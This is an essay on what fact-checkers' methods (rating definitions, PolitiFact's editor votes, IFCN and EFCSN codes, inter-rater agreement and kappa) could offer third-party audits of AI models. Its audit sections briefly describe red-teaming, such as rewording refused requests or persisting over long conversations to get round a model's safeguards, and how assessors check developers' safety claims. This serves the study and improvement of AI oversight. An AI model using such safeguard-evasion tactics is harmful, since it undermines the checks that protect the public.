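# What professional fact-checking methods offer third-party audits of AI systems

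## How fact-checks and AI audits work, and how agreement is measured

Fact-checking is a form of journalism in which reporters investigate whether a public statement is true and publish their answer with the evidence for it. It became a separate trade over the past 20 years or so. In May 2024 there were 439 independent fact-checking projects in 111 countries, according to Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein's *Show Me the Work* (2025), an interview study of ten fact-checkers. The term also refers to a different job, in which newspapers check their own reporters' copy before printing it.

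Third-party audits of AI systems are newer and less settled than fact-checking. A model's developer tests it and usually describes the tests and results in a report called a system card. An outside body may then examine the model, the card's claims about its abilities and safety, or the developer itself. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, concedes in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that no agreed technical standards exist for testing the most advanced models, so assessors design their studies differently and the results are hard to compare.

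Like AI auditors, fact-checkers need ways for several people with the same evidence to reach the same verdict, and for an outsider to retrace their steps. Fact-checkers have worked on this for longer, but whether their methods carry over to AI audits depends first on how similar the two jobs are.

### From claim to correction

Researchers count the steps of a fact-check differently. In *FACTors*, Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues (2025) list three (find a claim, retrieve evidence, judge the claim), followed by a verdict and often a report. In *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) list nine, but they do not assume that every organisation follows all nine or keeps to the order. The longer list is useful because it includes work that the shorter one does not show, such as putting a claim into a form that evidence could settle and correcting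 a verdict after publication.

Fact-checkers begin by choosing which claims to check. Staff at FactCheck.org, a project of the Annenberg Public Policy Center in the United States, read transcripts of talk shows, speeches and hearings, and try to spend equal time on Republicans and Democrats. The British organisation Full Fact gives priority to claims that could do people the most harm, according to its *How we fact check*. Fact-checkers do not check opinions, because no evidence could settle them, though Full Fact notes that an opinion sometimes looks like a factual claim.

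FactCheck.org also filters the claims it checks. Its staff look for statements they suspect are wrong, ask the speaker for support, and drop the matter if the support holds up, according to *Our Process* (updated in December 2025). Consistent with such filtering, *Fact-check?* (2026) reports that only 8.0% of the verdicts in the FACTors collection of 118,112 claims from 39 organisations were "true". The study does not establish which selection criteria produced so low a share, but the arithmetic below shows why anyone measuring agreement between fact-checkers has to account for it.

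Next the checker has to decide what the claim means. Suppose a minister says that violent crime has doubled. Police records and household surveys may show different trends, and the answer also depends on the starting year and on which offences count as violent. Kekatos and colleagues found no formal specification of this step in any of the 121 works they reviewed. In practice, checkers rely on their own judgement. Full Fact examines the assumption behind a claim as well as the evidence for it, because a speaker can use a correct figure to make a misleading point.

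Both organisations then try to contact the person who made the claim. FactCheck.org puts the burden of proof on the speaker, and its staff do their own research when the speaker offers no evidence or not enough. They want primary sources, such as roll-call votes from the House Clerk or employment data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Full Fact aims for at least two sources for a check's central claim, unless only one relevant source exists. The fact-checkers whom Warren and colleagues interviewed had the same preferences. One in Poland goes to migration officials for migration figures, and a Ukrainian journalist avoids citing news articles because the media add interpretation. When no document settles the point, they ask an expert.

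The accounts give little detail on how fact-checkers reach a verdict. Several interviewees struggled to explain it and spoke of instinct or long practice, though when pressed they pointed to the evidence. Their organisations use set procedures to compensate. In the Polish checker's team, everyone must agree before an article appears, which he regards as a guard against bias. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) describes how, at RMIT ABC Fact Check in Australia, a researcher and an expert fact-checker revise the draft before the whole team discusses the verdict. That team publishes its verdict on a fine-grained scale and, for its records, also classifies the claim as False, In-Between or True. FactCheck.org gives its conclusion without any such label. Much of this description comes from the people who do the work, and none of it shows whether a second team would have reached the same verdict.

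A verdict also depends on sources agreeing with one another. *Anatomy of a fact check*, an ethnographic study of working fact-checkers, stresses this reliance on factual coherence. A checker assessing a minister's crime figure cannot count the crimes herself, so she compares the figure with other records. If those records all share a flaw, her verdict will have it too.

Four people who did not work on a FactCheck.org story usually review it before publication, one of them word by word. At Full Fact, a second researcher reviews everything. Links to the sources let readers repeat the work. A Polish fact-checker told Warren and colleagues that her team avoids paid AI-recognition tools because readers could not use them. If new information materially changes a published story, FactCheck.org amends it and adds a dated note explaining what changed and why. Full Fact also asks the politician or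 journalist who made the claim to correct the record.

### Four kinds of outside assessment

A fact-checker can check a speech without anyone's permission, but an outside assessor of an AI model needs access from the developer to see more than the public product, so an assessment often starts with a negotiation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the companies with the most capable models, reports that developers typically grant this access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can also influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication.

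Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons development, which is the Frontier Model Forum's example of a safety claim. The assessor chooses which version of the model to test and what tools, instructions, software and computing budget it gets. A version with limited safety training can help, because it may reveal abilities that refusals would hide. The assessor then gives the model questions or tasks, ideally more than once, since the same prompt can produce different answers. People or an LLM judge (another language model used as a grader) score the results, and someone then has to argue from the scores whether the developer's claim holds.

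The auditors then write a report. Brundage and colleagues want the developer to be able to correct factual errors in it without unduly influencing its conclusions. They also want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, because models and the software around them change, which can make an accurate finding misleading within days or weeks.

People use "audit" and "evaluation" loosely for activities that have little in common. A capability test scores what a model can do, such as how well it answers questions about laboratory protocols. In red-teaming, testers look for ways around a model's safeguards, by rewording a refused request or persisting over a long conversation. One success proves that a weakness exists, but testers may fail only because they lacked skill or time.

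The Frontier Model Forum uses the term "confirmation" for checking a developer's written claim, and describes three ways to do it. The assessor can rerun the developer's tests, ask whether they measure the right thing, or follow the reasoning from the results to the claim and look for gaps. A typical gap is treating a lack of evidence for a danger as evidence that there is no danger. According to the Forum, reruns often expose subtle problems, such as coding errors or a model whose answers change with small changes in wording. An assessor who only read the documents would miss these problems.

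An audit of a company's practices has a wider scope. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors read governance records, interview staff, and examine information security and the models a company uses only internally, since a model can cause harm even if it is never sold. Such an audit would check the company's claims and also measure the company against outside standards. The proposal sets out four levels of assurance, so that readers can tell how much an auditor took on trust.

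Of these activities, checking a developer's claim most resembles fact-checking. In both, the checker starts with someone else's statement, asks the speaker for evidence, and gives a verdict on the statement. "Cannot meaningfully assist" and "violent crime has doubled" are both too vague to check as they stand. For the first, the checker must establish who is being assisted, such as a novice or a trained virologist, and what the assistance is being compared with, such as a search engine. Capability tests and red-teaming produce evidence that such a check can use, so they are more like the work of a statistics office than that of a fact-checker. An audit of practices is more like a financial audit.

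Audits differ from fact-checks in who can see the evidence. A fact-checker's primary sources are mostly public, and readers can follow the links. The company being audited often holds the auditor's best evidence, and Brundage and colleagues accept that much of it should stay confidential, so outsiders may see only a summary or a redacted report. The categories used here come from the Forum and *Frontier AI Auditing*. The Forum represents companies that undergo assessment, and it describes outside work as a complement to their own. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues for more outside scrutiny, and several of its authors work for organisations that provide it.

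### Reliability and validity

When two assessors check the same claim and agree, how reassuring their agreement should be depends on the reliability and validity of their method. A method is reliable if repeated or independent measurements give the same result, and valid if it measures what its makers intend it to measure.

Raters can agree perfectly and all be wrong. Suppose three raters grade a model's answers under a written rule to mark an answer harmful if it names a dangerous pathogen. One answer names no pathogen but supplies the missing step in preparing one. All three raters mark it harmless, because the rule tests for a pathogen's name rather than for whether the answer is dangerous. Adding more raters under the same rule would not correct the error.

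Real tests run this risk. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that reviewers ask whether a test of pathogen knowledge measures the ability to create a weapon or merely knowledge of general microbiology. It raises the same doubt about "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model searches for hidden text in deliberately vulnerable software. A high score might reflect offensive hacking ability or skill at solving puzzles.

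Disagreement between raters puts a lower limit on their error rate. If every answer is either harmful or harmless, then whenever two raters disagree, one of them must be wrong. Two raters who disagree on 10 answers out of 100 have therefore made at least 10 errors in 200 ratings, an average error rate of at least 5%. The rate could be much higher, because both raters may be wrong on any of the 90 answers where they agree. So poor agreement is enough to reject a set of ratings, but good agreement doesn't show that the ratings are right.

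### Kappa and its relatives

The simplest measure of inter-rater agreement is the share of items on which the raters give the same answer. Its weakness is that raters will match some of the time even if they mark at random, and most of the time if one category is very common. Kappa corrects for this. *Detecting and Monitoring Hate Speech in Twitter* (2019), a study in which people labelled tweets, gives a formula equivalent to this one:

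kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The numerator is the raters' agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, and the denominator is the largest value that difference could have. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and less agreement than chance gives a negative number.

Take two raters who each judge the same 100 model answers, with invented figures:

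| | Rater B: harmful | Rater B: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: harmful | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Rater A: harmless | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 90 of 100 answers, so observed agreement is 0.90. Each rater called 10% of the answers harmful. If they had assigned labels at random at those rates, both would have said "harmful" 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01 of the time and "harmless" 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81 of the time, so chance agreement is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44.

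Kappa (0.44) is much lower than raw agreement (0.90) because harmful answers are rare. If Rater B were replaced by someone who marked every answer harmless without reading it, the two raters would still agree on 90 of the 100 answers, so raw agreement would stay at 0.90, but kappa would drop to 0. Even the original raters, who read the answers carefully, agreed poorly on the harmful ones, which matter most to an auditor. At least one of them flagged 15 answers, and they agreed on only 5 of those. If they had the same ten disagreements but agreed that 45 answers were harmful and 45 were harmless, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.80.

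Correcting for chance can lower the agreement score too much, though. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist* (2026), a health-care study, eight raters applied a checklist to 20 extracts from medical records. On one item they reached 97% agreement but a kappa of 0.027. The study attributes such results to heavily skewed responses, and the low kappa does not show that the raters were guessing. Kappa estimates chance agreement from how often raters use each label. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* (2024) objects that kappa therefore gives no credit to raters who choose one label most of the time because they correctly see that most cases belong there.

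Other coefficients avoid the problem but have drawbacks. Gwet's AC1 stays very close to raw agreement when all the agreement falls in a single category, according to *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (2014). But by that measure, the rater who never reads anything would score about 0.89 against Rater A. For rare harms, it is safest to publish the full table of counts, so that readers can calculate any of these measures themselves. The same applies to comparisons of fact-checkers, because they seldom rate claims "true".

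The calculation above is Cohen's kappa, which is for two raters. Fleiss' kappa can be used for more than two. It averages the share of rater pairs who agree on each item, and estimates chance agreement from how often the raters as a group used each category. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and it can be used with missing ratings and with ordered or numerical scales.

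Weighted kappa measures agreement on ordered scales, where a small disagreement should count less than a large one. On a five-point scale from True to False, the common quadratic weights count a one-step gap as a sixteenth of a gap from end to end. Counting only exact matches can hide partial agreement. In *Digital Tooth Colour Acquisition* (2026), a dental study, two devices for reading tooth shade matched exactly on a quarter of the teeth and came within one step on roughly half, yet ordinary kappa was close to zero, lowered by the narrow range of shades. A weighted kappa is hard to interpret unless the report states the weights, which the analyst chooses.

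Researchers often describe kappa values using conventional labels. A widely used table by Landis and Koch labels 0.2 to 0.4 "fair", 0.4 to 0.6 "moderate" and 0.6 to 0.8 "substantial". Landis and Koch acknowledged that the cut-offs were arbitrary, as *Reliability and validity of a nutrition and physical activity environmental self-assessment* (2007) points out. *The clubfoot assessment protocol (CAP)* (2005) uses a table by Altman that labels a kappa of 0.15 "poor", whereas Landis and Koch would call it "slight". The people who labelled tweets for hate speech averaged 0.588, just below "substantial". The two invented raters' kappa of 0.44 is "moderate" on both tables, although they agreed on only a third of the answers that either of them thought harmful.

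## What fact-checkers' rules require

Agreement between raters means little unless they use each label to mean the same thing. Fact-checkers publish definitions of their labels, and many also publish how their editors decide on a verdict, what evidence they accept and how they correct mistakes. AI auditors could borrow these rules, although the definitions are less clear-cut than they seem.

### The labels and what they measure

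PolitiFact, which a Florida newspaper set up in 2007, rates statements on a six-step scale, the Truth-O-Meter. The Washington Post's Fact Checker column gives false or misleading claims up to four Pinocchios. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, defines the ratings that outside fact-checkers choose from when they review posts on its platforms. The table condenses the definitions in PolitiFact's *The Principles of the Truth-O-Meter*, the Post's guide, which Ballotpedia reprints in *The methodologies of fact-checking*, and Meta's *Content ratings fact-checkers use* (2024).

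| Publisher | Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | True | Accurate, with nothing significant missing |
| | Mostly True | Accurate, but needs clarification or more information |
| | Half True | Partly accurate, but omits important details or takes things out of context |
| | Mostly False | Has an element of truth, but ignores critical facts that would change the impression |
| | False | Not accurate |
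| | Pants on Fire | Not accurate, and makes a ridiculous claim |
| Washington Post | Geppetto Checkmark | True |
| | One Pinocchio | Selective or exaggerated, but with no outright falsehood |
| | Two Pinocchios | Significant omissions or exaggerations, with or without a factual error |
| | Three Pinocchios | Significant factual error or obvious contradiction |
| | Four Pinocchios | "Whoppers" |
| Meta | False | No basis in fact, such as a fake quote or an invented event |
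| | Altered | Edited or synthetic media that could mislead people about something with no basis in fact |
| | Partly False | Some inaccuracies, or a mix of true and false claims in which the false ones do not predominate |
| | Missing Context | Implies a false claim without stating it |
| | Satire | Irony or exaggeration that a reasonable user might not recognise at once |
| | True | Nothing inaccurate or misleading |

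Glenn Kessler, the main author of the Washington Post's Fact Checker column since 2011, left the newspaper on July 31, 2025. The Post had not named a successor when he announced his departure, according to Indicator's *The Washington Post's Fact Checker leaves newspaper with future of column uncertain*, so the Pinocchios described here are from his tenure. Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States in 2025 but not elsewhere, according to the *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) by the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), which sets standards for fact-checkers worldwide.

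All three publishers combine more than one kind of judgement in a single label. The clearest example is PolitiFact's Pants on Fire, which differs from False only in requiring that the claim also be ridiculous, a word PolitiFact does not define. Two editors who agree on every fact can therefore disagree on the rating, and an unweighted kappa would count that disagreement as heavily as one between True and False.

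The middle ratings on the Truth-O-Meter depend on both accuracy and completeness. Suppose the minister who says that violent crime has doubled is quoting a real figure but counting from a year when violent crime was unusually low. The claim is Half True if the choice of year is an "important detail" and Mostly False if it is a "critical fact". The definitions give editors little help in deciding which it is.

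Kessler also took the speaker's record into account. A politician who kept repeating a debunked statistic could get more Pinocchios for it, so the same sentence might get two one month and three the next. He later added a "Bottomless Pinocchio", largely because of President Trump's repeated false claims. An upside-down Pinocchio marked a change of position. PolitiFact rates changes of position on a separate three-step scale, the Flip-O-Meter, which keeps that judgement out of its accuracy ratings, and it could have rated ridiculousness separately too.

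Meta's ratings have no single order, so they don't form a scale. Altered describes how a piece of media was made, and Satire describes its genre. Under Meta's rules, a genuine video offered as proof of an unrelated event is False, while a doctored video of an event that never happened is Altered, though both may deceive viewers equally. A weighted kappa would make no sense for these ratings, since nobody can say how many steps separate Altered from Satire.

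PolitiFact also has no rating for claims that nobody can prove or disprove. It puts the burden of proof on the speaker, so a False rating may rest on contrary evidence or partly on the speaker's failure to supply supporting evidence. When an interviewer asked about adding an "unproven" rating, PolitiFact's Jon Greenberg replied that changing the scale would be "a big deal" and that the current one caused no huge problems. The Post had a symbol, the scales of justice, for claims that were too hard to verify or needed more data. An AI auditor would need a similar rating to distinguish claims that tests have refuted from claims that lack support because nobody has run an adequate test. For example, a developer's claim that its model cannot help a novice build a weapon could fall into either group.

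### Whether to rate at all

*World of trade-offs*, a set of interviews by the Reynolds Journalism Institute, cites a Duke Reporters' Lab figure that 70 per cent of 188 fact-checking outlets used rating scales. FactCheck.org is the best-known outlet that does not use one. Its former director, Brooks Jackson, argued in 2012 that ratings are subjective by nature. Some statements are clearly true and some provably false, he wrote, but there is no agreed way to measure the degree of falsehood in between.

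Jackson's example was a senator who said that a majority of Americans were conservative. In the poll PolitiFact cited, 40% called themselves conservative, 35% moderate and 21% liberal. PolitiFact rated the claim Mostly True and later Half True. Jackson wrote that FactCheck.org would have called it false, and that the senator could correctly have said that conservatives outnumbered either of the other groups.

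The example supports part of Jackson's case. PolitiFact's change of mind suggests that the boundary between its two ratings is unclear, and his sentence gives readers more information than either label. But his approach also requires judgement about whether to put "false" or "the senator had a point" first, and without a label, outsiders will find it harder to see whether FactCheck.org makes that choice consistently.

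Other critics worry about the effect on readers. CNN fact-checker Daniel Dale thinks colourful labels turn the truth into entertainment, and he prefers a summary written for each claim. A critic in the *Columbia Journalism Review* called Pinocchios "misleadingly specific". Jim Drinkard, a former Associated Press editor, objects to tallying ratings because the sitting president speaks most and gets the most scrutiny, so he will always have the longest list of falsehoods, however honest he is.

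Kessler defended the Pinocchios on commercial grounds. He called them "a marketing gimmick" and said that a newspaper has to offer readers a bottom line, while FactCheck.org wasn't trying to sell newspapers. Bill Adair, who founded PolitiFact and designed its meter, says that the rating is for readers in a hurry and the article is for everyone else. Angie Holan, then PolitiFact's editor, told Poynter (2017), the news site of the journalism institute that now owns PolitiFact, that ratings are like the stars a critic gives a film or restaurant.

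Two of the replies concern the quality of the checking. According to a list of pros and cons from Poynter, a rating forces the reporter to reach a conclusion, and because ratings anger people, reporters have to build the strongest case they can. Lucas Graves, a scholar who has studied fact-checkers at work, adds that ratings let people track a speaker's record over time. They also let people track the fact-checker's record. Researchers can compare two organisations' ratings of the same claim (the next section covers the results), but prose verdicts give them much less to compare.

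For comparing verdicts, fixed definitions matter more than the labels themselves. Poynter (2015) reported that the Australian ABC Fact Check often tailored its labels to the claim, using terms such as "Cherrypicking" and "More to the Story". Such labels are short and easy to read, but they make verdicts little easier to compare than prose does. Graves advises fact-checkers not to present ratings as more than the judgement of experienced journalists trying to be consistent.

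### How PolitiFact's editors vote

The reporter who researches a claim at PolitiFact also proposes its rating. An assigning editor reviews the draft with the reporter, and the two agree on a rating. The editor then takes the rated draft to two more editors, and all four discuss it. They ask whether the statement is literally true, whether it can be read another way, whether the speaker supplied evidence that proves it, and how PolitiFact has handled similar statements before. The three editors vote, and two votes decide the rating. After further edits, PolitiFact publishes the check.

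Graves sat in on 25 of these meetings for a 2013 dissertation, which Ballotpedia summarises. Most lasted 10 to 15 minutes, though a few disagreements took hours or needed a second meeting. The editors strongly preferred unanimity and usually got it. One panel reached a decision only after PolitiFact replaced an editor who could not make up their mind.

When the American Press Institute asked how PolitiFact's partners across the country reach consistent conclusions, the answer began with this panel of three editors. Their votes are not independent ratings, because the editors see a proposed rating before they form their own and hear one another's arguments before they vote. One of the three has already agreed to the proposal, so it needs only one more vote to pass. Adair (2007), in *Behind the Meter*, described much the same order in PolitiFact's first weeks, when editors read the reporter's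 recommendation and then met by phone to decide.

Frequent unanimity cannot show that PolitiFact's ratings are reliable, because editors who defer to one another would also agree. Suppose that claims are either true or false and that each of three editors, working alone, is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority of them will be right about 90% of the time, and all three will agree in only 52% of cases. If two of the editors always follow the third, the panel will be unanimous every time but right only 80% of the time. Real panels fall somewhere between these extremes.

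Discussion can still improve a verdict. Greenberg described a case in which PolitiFact's Washington team leaned towards Mostly False for a claim by Trump about his poll numbers. An editor in Florida cited PolitiFact's past rulings to argue that the number was wrong but not wrong enough to mislead, and the final rating was Mostly True, two steps higher. Three people rating without discussion might not have heard that argument.

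Relying on past rulings makes new ratings consistent with old ones, including any that were wrong. The Post also consulted its earlier checks, though its Fact Checker team was mainly three people, one of whom produced videos. Kessler recalled opening an email "with great trepidation" from a reader who had noticed him rating the same claim years apart, but the ratings matched. He also recalled that a claim by Trump nearly got One Pinocchio before he realised that the team would have treated the same words from Barack Obama more harshly.

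PolitiFact's vote is a form of adjudication, which means it settles disagreement, but it takes place before anyone has measured how much disagreement there was. An organisation could measure disagreement first by having each editor write down a rating before the meeting, without seeing the reporter's. The panel would then argue and vote as PolitiFact's does now. PolitiFact's published procedure doesn't include these independent ratings.

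### Sources, replies and corrections

Fact-checkers' rules on evidence are more exacting than their rules on ratings. IFCN has a Code of Principles, and IFCN's *PolitiFact* (2020), the public record of PolitiFact's application to renew its membership, sets out the criteria. A signatory must:

- identify the source of all significant evidence, with links where possible, so that readers can repeat the work;
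- use the best primary source available, and explain any use of a secondary one;
- check every key element of a claim against more than one named source, unless only one relevant source exists;
- disclose any interest that might affect a source's evidence;
- present the relevant evidence on both sides.

The European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN) has a similar code. Its *Code of Standards* (2022) requires two sources for a check's central claim only, as does Full Fact. It is stricter about anonymous sources. Members may use one only if naming the person would endanger them and if named sources or material evidence support what they say. Someone other than the author must edit every check. The code also encourages members to archive the original claim and all the evidence, because web pages change. An auditor who kept only a link to an AI model would run the same risk, because the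 model could change too.

Organisations with similar aims can use quite different methods. PolitiFact interviews people on the record, lists its sources with every check and independently verifies whatever a campaign tells it. If it has to cite a news report based on unnamed sources, it warns readers that it could not confirm the report. The Post sometimes cited anonymous sources, and Kessler preferred not to rely on subject experts, even for complex data.

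PolitiFact's usual research also includes reviewing what other fact-checkers have found. This saves work and may catch errors, but when PolitiFact agrees with another organisation, the two verdicts may not be independent. Auditors have the same problem if they read a developer's system card or an earlier audit before running their own tests.

PolitiFact always tries to contact whoever made the claim. IFCN requires this only where possible. Under its rules, a speaker's silence should not delay the check, and fact-checkers may skip the step for safety or other legitimate reasons. If the speaker responds by adding caveats, the fact-checker may still check the original claim. This rule would suit audits well, since a developer shown an awkward result might be tempted to narrow its claim. The European code gives a right of reply, "when appropriate and possible", to the source of an inaccurate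 claim and to anyone who faces significant criticism.

Correction rules depend on how serious the error is. If a mistake changes a PolitiFact rating or the general thrust of a check, the correction goes at the top of the page, with a link to an archived copy of the old version. Lesser factual errors get a note at the bottom, and PolitiFact fixes typos without a note. The European code requires corrections of substantial mistakes to explain how the mistake happened and to go out through the same channels as the original. Members must also keep a public record of recent corrections.

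Fact-checking organisations differ in how they treat new information. PolitiFact rates a statement on what people knew at the time. According to The Washington Post's *About The Fact Checker*, the Post considered a fact-check "never really finished" and would revise a rating if new information changed its factual basis. PolitiFact's approach seems fairer to the speaker, and the Post's more useful to a reader who wants to know what is true now. An audit report has readers whose claims it checks as well as readers who want current information, so auditors would need to date the evidence behind each verdict.

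### Who checks the fact-checkers

IFCN launched its code in September 2016. IFCN's *International Fact-Checking Network fact-checkers' code of principles* (2021) reports that it began vetting applicants in January 2017, after Facebook announced that it would accept only signatories as fact-checking partners. Signatories voted for a revised version that took effect in March 2020, Poynter reported, and IFCN (2025) announced another full review for 2025 and 2026.

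To qualify, an organisation must exist only to check facts and must have published at least one check a week for six months, or for a year in countries that already have five signatories. At least 75% of its checks must concern the welfare of individuals or society. No state, party or politician may control its output. Other criteria cover fairness, sources, funding, methods and corrections.

An outside assessor, typically a journalism professor, researcher or media consultant, marks the application against each criterion. IFCN has published the applications and the assessors' remarks since 2018, according to Poynter (2018), so anyone can see how thorough an assessment was. Laurent Bigot, who assessed PolitiFact in 2020, found it compliant on every criterion. The criteria on sources required him to inspect a random sample of fact-checks. His remarks on those criteria are about a sentence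 each, and most begin "In view of what we have observed". They don't include the sample size or the number of fact-checks that met the standard.

The evidence on fairness was even weaker. IFCN asks applicants to choose ten checks that demonstrate their non-partisanship. PolitiFact sent five checks of claims by Democrats and five of claims by Republicans, and Bigot wrote that he found no example of unfair treatment. Because the applicant picks the sample, it can show that fair checks exist but not how common they are. An audit of an AI system would have the same problem if the developer chose which test results the auditor saw.

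Assessors have prompted organisations to make changes. Bigot got PolitiFact to state on its website that it may not respond to some complaints. In IFCN's *The Journal.ie* (2018), an assessor marked an Irish fact-checker "partially compliant" on one item, then changed the mark after the organisation updated that section. Inconsistent ratings are harder for an assessor to spot, and for an organisation to fix, than a missing policy statement.

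IFCN also has ties to some of the organisations it certifies. The Poynter Institute, a nonprofit journalism school, runs the network and has owned PolitiFact since 2018. Kessler sat on the advisory board, which helps oversee the verification process, while he ran the Post's Fact Checker. Outside assessors and published reports reduce the risk of favouritism, but auditors of AI companies who set up a similar scheme would be wise to choose an owner with no auditing business of its own.

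PolitiFact renewed its commitment every year from 2017. IFCN now reviews organisations every two years once they have renewed five times. IFCN says it considered 226 applications in 2024 and certified 116 organisations, which brought the total to 182 in 57 countries. Some of the remaining applications may still have been under review. The public can complain about a signatory, and IFCN passes credible complaints to assessors. The main penalty is the loss of signatory status, which also ends eligibility for Meta's programme, a large source of income for many fact-checkers.

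The European network's procedure is more elaborate. Two assessors evaluate each application independently, and neither knows who the other is. They cannot work for a member organisation, and they rotate so that the same pair does not assess an organisation twice in a row. Each has 30 days and earns €350, according to EFCSN. The network also consults existing members from the applicant's country or region, who know the local context but may compete with the applicant for readers and grants. The governance body must hear the assessors but can overrule them. It decides by a two-thirds majority and must explain its decision. Membership lasts 24 months, and renewal follows the same procedure.

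Sanctions under EFCSN's code range from a private reprimand, through a public reprimand and suspension of voting rights or membership for three months to three years, to expulsion with a ban on reapplying for three to five years. Complainants must go to the fact-checker first, and the network will not take up a complaint about a single article unless it involves a significant breach of the code. An outside assessor gives an opinion on each serious case, and the accused organisation can defend itself. The code states that neither the assessors nor the governance body has the power to verify what members declare about their funding and ownership. It relies on the threat of sanctions if a false statement comes to light.

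### Consistency without measurement

Both codes require members to apply the same standards to equivalent claims, whoever made them, but neither provides a way to measure whether members do so. None of IFCN's 26 criteria on eligibility, fairness, sources, funding and methods, and no article of the European code, requires an organisation to calculate or publish how often its raters agree. The European code requires members to define any rating system they use, but not to test whether two editors given the same definitions and evidence would choose the same rating.

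Members also don't have to disclose split votes or the rating the reporter first proposed. PolitiFact's procedure produces both for every claim it rates, so publishing them would take little extra work. Readers could then see which verdicts were close, although the votes would not amount to an agreement statistic because they are not independent.

The codes treat replication as something a reader could do using a check's links and source lists. Assessors look for these, but nobody has to carry out the replication. The public record of corrections is no substitute for replication, because it contains only the errors that someone noticed and reported. IFCN's assessors already draw random samples of published checks to inspect the sourcing. If a second team rated the same sample without seeing the original verdicts, IFCN would have its first figures on how often fact-checkers reach the same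 verdict.

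## Comparisons of published verdicts

Fact-checkers' codes don't require them to measure agreement, but outsiders can measure it by finding claims that two organisations have checked and comparing the verdicts. Studies that have done this report agreement rates from 64% to nearly 100%. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers decided whether two fact-checks concerned the same claim and whether two ratings amounted to the same verdict.

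### Agreement that something is wrong

Some of the highest rates of agreement come from Michelle Amazeen, a communication scholar. Joseph Uscinski and Ryden Butler had argued that fact-checkers used unscientific methods to choose statements, weigh evidence and reach verdicts. In a study included in her reply, *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* (2015), Amazeen found "a high level of consistency". She had begun comparing verdicts a few years earlier, using television advertisements from American presidential campaigns.

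In her doctoral dissertation, *Blind Spots*, Amazeen (2012) divided the 285 English-language ads that aired during the 2008 general election into 2,948 claims. FactCheck.org had reviewed 70 of the ads and PolitiFact 30. Both had reviewed the same 21 ads, and both had given a verdict on 44 of the claims in them. Verdicts on ads are easy to match because the two organisations are nearly always judging the same words in the same setting.

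Amazeen counted two verdicts as agreeing if both organisations found the claim entirely true or both found something wrong with it. The organisations agreed on 39 of the 44 claims (89%). On four of the other five, PolitiFact gave a rating but FactCheck.org thought the wording or the evidence too unclear for a ruling. The fifth claim came from an ad for John McCain, which said that his running mate, Sarah Palin, "took on oil producers". FactCheck.org called this misleading because the ad contrasted her with Barack Obama, who had also tried to take them on. PolitiFact rated the claim True, but it was checking a line from one of Palin's speeches, without the ad's comparison.

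The two organisations both found fault with 38 claims and both accepted only one. Excluding the four claims without a FactCheck.org ruling, they agreed on 39 of 40, and kappa is about 0.66. This kappa depends heavily on the one claim they both accepted. If FactCheck.org had found fault with it, raw agreement would still have been 95%, but kappa would have been zero.

The result also depends on where Amazeen drew the line between true and flawed claims. When she counted PolitiFact's Mostly True as true, agreement fell from 89% to 77%, because FactCheck.org had called several of those claims misleading. FactCheck.org also mainly published verdicts on claims in which it had found errors, so the two organisations had few chances to agree that a claim was true.

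The American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns* gives even higher figures for ads. It compares FactCheck.org, PolitiFact and The Washington Post's Fact Checker on 53 claims from 2008 and 97 from 2012. Each combination of organisations agreed at least 95% of the time, and the 2012 percentages imply only two disagreements. Amazeen told Poynter (2017) that she had treated all degrees of inaccuracy alike because her earlier work found little correspondence between PolitiFact's scale and the Post's. For example, One Pinocchio did not consistently mean Mostly True. Her studies are therefore good evidence that fact-checkers agree on which ads are inaccurate, but they don't test agreement on how inaccurate the ads are.

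Marietta, Barker and Bowser (2015), in *Fact-Checking Polarized Politics*, reached a much less favourable conclusion about the same three organisations. They examined fact-checks on whether climate change exists, how much influence racism has, and what consequences the national debt will have. They found "substantial differences" in both the questions the organisations asked and the answers they gave. Lee and colleagues, who later summarised the study, reported that the three agreed about climate change and disagreed about the debt. Only PolitiFact had checked claims about racism.

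Matching verdicts by topic is much looser than matching them by claim. If one organisation checks whether the debt has doubled and another checks whether it will cause a recession, one could answer "true" and the other "false" without contradicting each other. Marietta and colleagues wanted to know whether fact-checks help citizens decide which side of a dispute to believe, and differences in the questions checked matter for that purpose. But those differences are little evidence of whether two fact-checkers given the same claim would reach the same verdict. The same caution applies to two AI audits that both cover "biological risk" but test different claims about it.

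### Disagreement about how wrong

The political scientist Chloe Lim used a stricter test than Amazeen's, asking whether PolitiFact and the Post gave the same claim the same rating. She collected 1,178 fact-checks from PolitiFact and 325 from the Post, all of statements by candidates in the 2016 presidential race. Two people compared the titles by hand and found 77 claims that both organisations had checked.

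*Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) puts the overlap between PolitiFact and the Washington Post at one statement in ten. That matches the counts if each shared claim is counted twice, once for each organisation. The 77 shared claims are about 7% of PolitiFact's checks and 24% of the Post's.

The two organisations agreed on 49 of the 77 claims (64%), according to the summary by Altuncu and colleagues. The Washington Stand, a Christian news and commentary site, quotes a kappa of 0.47 from the paper, which is "moderate" on the usual scales for interpreting kappa. Lim found that the organisations agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less on statements in the Half True to Mostly False range. PolitiFact's definitions barely separate those two ratings.

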